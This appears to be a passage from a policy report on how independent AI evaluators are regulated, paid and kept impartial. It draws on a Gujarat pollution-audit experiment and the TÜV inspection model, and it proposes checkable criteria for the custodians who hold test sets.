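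### Which rules bind anyone

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the American laws and bills on independent evaluation, few of which require developers to do anything.

| Rule | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | Sets conditions for evaluators on control, disclosure and recusal |
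| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties in the EU AI Act | Calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Requires yearly audits of large developers by "competent" and "financially independent" auditors |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, voluntary for developers | Lets the state approve evaluators that show expertise and independence |
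| California AB 1405 | Enacted, binding on AI auditors | Requires auditors to register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, voluntary pilot | Lets the state select up to five evaluators |
| FRONTIER AI Act (US) | Introduced in Congress | Would require assessments every six months by licensed evaluators |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU code, and Meta has refused to. A signatory can go without an outside evaluator if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These exceptions are sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that didn't want an evaluator could search half-heartedly. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be.

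The Illinois law is the strictest in force in the United States, but it still lets the developer choose its auditor. Under the Connecticut pilot, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, which makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to the company. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

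A custodian that only publishes a leaderboard probably falls outside most of these laws. Arena and ARC Prize rank models whether or not a developer needs an audit, and their readers have to rely on the rules each organization has written for itself.

### Pooled payment, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues compare today's AI testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The researchers' remedy is to make developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. (Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could gain from such a scheme.)

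A law would require developers to pay fees in advance into a common fund. The fees would rise with the amount and difficulty of the testing. An administrator would hold the money, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. A public body would approve the budget, and independent accountants would audit the fund every year.

An oversight body would approve evaluators separately for each kind of work, so that a specialist in classroom software couldn't take on a hacking test. Approved evaluators would bid for an assignment by submitting a plan with their question, methods, evidence and price. A committee of fixed-term members would choose among qualified bidders by competition or rotation. The developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

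The administrator would pay at agreed stages, such as when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered its report. The evaluator would get no extra money for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

The developer and the oversight body would receive the full findings, as would regulators and courts where they had to act. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The fund administrator wouldn't receive the findings, so it couldn't reward an evaluator for a convenient conclusion.

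This plan would need one change for private test sets, because a full record of the test would contain the questions, which the developer must not keep. The developer should get its scores and a description of its model's weaknesses, while the oversight body holds the complete record. If the developer disputed a score, a second evaluator could look at the questions on its behalf.

Many of the necessary bodies don't exist, and building them would take years. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. Tech Policy Press published a simpler plan, in which developers would voluntarily pay into a fund that their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. This could begin much sooner, but if developers can leave whenever they like, an evaluator still has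 to worry about annoying the largest contributor.

### Public money and the TÜV model

Governments can avoid the pool by paying for tests from taxes, as Britain does and the United States does in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. But public bodies have salary caps and depend on politicians for their budgets, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to shield the oversight body from both.

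Germany's TÜV organisations offer another model. They grew out of nineteenth-century associations that checked steam boilers, and they now inspect cars, lifts and industrial equipment under rules set by law. Car owners must have their cars inspected and pay the fee, but they can choose between competing inspection companies. An AI version would make testing compulsory and let developers choose from a list of approved private evaluators.

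| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current private contracts | The developer | The developer | The evaluator wants repeat business |
| Voluntary pool | Developers together | Depends on the pool's rules | Developers can stop paying |
| Compulsory pool | Developers together | An independent committee | It needs new laws and new bodies |
| Direct public funding | Taxpayers | The government | Politicians can cut or silence it |
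| TÜV model | The developer | The developer, from an approved list | The evaluator still wants repeat business |

The TÜV model works better for cars than it would for AI. An inspector loses little by failing a van whose owner has no other vehicles to inspect. There are only a few leading AI developers, so an evaluator that lost one as a customer might lose a fifth of its income. A TÜV company has also failed in a case closer to AI testing. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of a paying customer, the French manufacturer PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

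### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the strongest evidence on auditor payment. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as a developer can now commission a test of its own model.

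The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules and left the others under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then revisited some factories unannounced and remeasured the same pollutants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

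Engineers took independent measurements at factories in both groups to check the auditors' reports. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' honesty.

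The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received honest reports.

The experiment can't show which rule had the most effect, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks together. A government that copied only the fixed fee might see a much smaller benefit.

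### What carries over to AI testing

In Gujarat, firms that worked under both systems gave better reports when the factory didn't choose them. Of the study's results, this one applies best to AI evaluators. Their defenders often point to their staff's integrity, which may well be high, but that isn't a reason to leave the payment system unchanged.

Re-checks should also work, and would be cheaper than sending engineers back to a factory. Suppose a custodian marks a model's answers to 300 questions and gets ten of the marks wrong in the developer's favour. If a second body re-marks 60 answers at random, it has a 90% chance of examining at least one of the ten. For this, the custodian would have to keep every answer and let the second body read the questions.

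Random assignment is harder to copy. In Gujarat, any competent auditor who put a probe in the same chimney should have got roughly the same reading. AI evaluators often use their own private questions, so changing the evaluator also changes the test. Random assignment could give one developer an easy biology test and another a hard one, which would make the comparison less fair. The fund could give every model the same tests and randomly choose who runs and marks them, but then each custodian would have to share its questions with other evaluators.

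The factories were also legally required to undergo audits, a duty most AI developers don't yet have. A factory that disliked its auditor still had to be audited, while an AI developer can refuse access to an unreleased model or delay it until the results no longer matter. Pooled money wouldn't help an evaluator without access. Adan and colleagues add that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk legal threats or losing their access.

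There is also no reason to expect an 80% reduction in false results. Auditors in Gujarat were falsifying reports on a huge scale, and nobody has found anything similar among AI evaluators. Softened wording and unpublished tests are more likely problems, and they are harder to measure. The effect on developers' behaviour might also be smaller, because a factory that broke the pollution limit could be closed, whereas a developer whose model gets an alarming score often faces no fixed penalty.

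### Too few evaluators, too little money

Strict rules could exclude many people who know how to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' own staff. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues instead that METR, SecureBio, security companies and large audit firms already have much of the necessary skill. Both may be right, because a large audit firm can check records and contracts but may have nobody who can write good test questions about viruses.

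The scarcity is a good reason not to ban everyone who has worked in industry, but a weak reason to skip disclosure, which takes an evaluator almost no effort. Rules can also limit what people do without excluding them. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, those with ties to a relevant drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. A custodian could likewise let a former OpenAI engineer write hacking tasks but keep that engineer out of decisions about OpenAI's scores.

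Industry money helps pay for tests that might not otherwise exist, such as FrontierMath and the Virology Capabilities Test. If test makers turned down all such money, the field would have fewer and smaller tests.

But a developer can pay for a test without owning it or seeing the answers. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the American government and car manufacturers. Separate committees oversee the research and review the results, independently of the sponsors. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for new methods and new evaluators, and that money could pay for private test sets. A developer could also put several years' money into a trust that it can't cancel, as Meta did with $130 million for the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions. Once the money runs out, though, the recipient depends on the donor again.

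### Why there should be several custodians

A single public custodian would solve some of these problems, because it could have a stable budget, good security and a legal right to test every model. But one leak could spoil the country's only test of a dangerous ability, and one faulty answer key could mislead everyone who relied on it. A new minister could also stop publication, as reportedly happened at CAISI.

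Several custodians could each write their own questions on the same subject, following a common plan. They wouldn't have to share them, so no dangerous item would need a second copy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with a developer. Rotation would also protect the questions, because with three custodians taking turns, each test would go to a developer's servers only for every third model.

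Outsiders could then compare results, as they could with a second version of PortBench. The comparison would expose a large bias but miss a small one. If each test has 300 questions and models A and B both score near 50%, chance alone could make A's lead over B differ between the tests by about 11 points. In practice the figure would be somewhat lower, because models tend to get the same questions right.

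The custodians also have to be independent of each other. Three nonprofits with the same main donor, advisers and virologists could all make the same mistake. A mixture of government, university and nonprofit custodians, preferably in more than one country, would be safer. It would cost more, since experts would have to write every test separately, but the cost is small compared with what developers spend on the models.

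### Criteria an outsider can check

An outsider could check a custodian against these criteria without seeing a single question:

- The page with the scores names everyone who paid for the test or owns part of the custodian, with amounts.
- A dated list shows who has the questions, who has the answers, and which developers' servers have received either.
- The custodian publishes its contract terms on ownership, exclusive access and the right to publish.
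- Every developer can get the same access at the same published price, and no fee depends on the result.
- The custodian names staff and board members who have worked for, advised or held shares in a developer or its competitors in the past four years, and the decisions they stayed out of.
- Before testing starts, the custodian publishes a dated hash of its questions and test plan.
- Each year it publishes the number of evaluations it began, published and abandoned, including tests of models that never came out.
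- A named reviewer whom neither the custodian nor a developer chose has examined a random sample of the questions and published the error rate.
- At least one other custodian, with different main funders, has published results for the same models on its own questions in the same subject.
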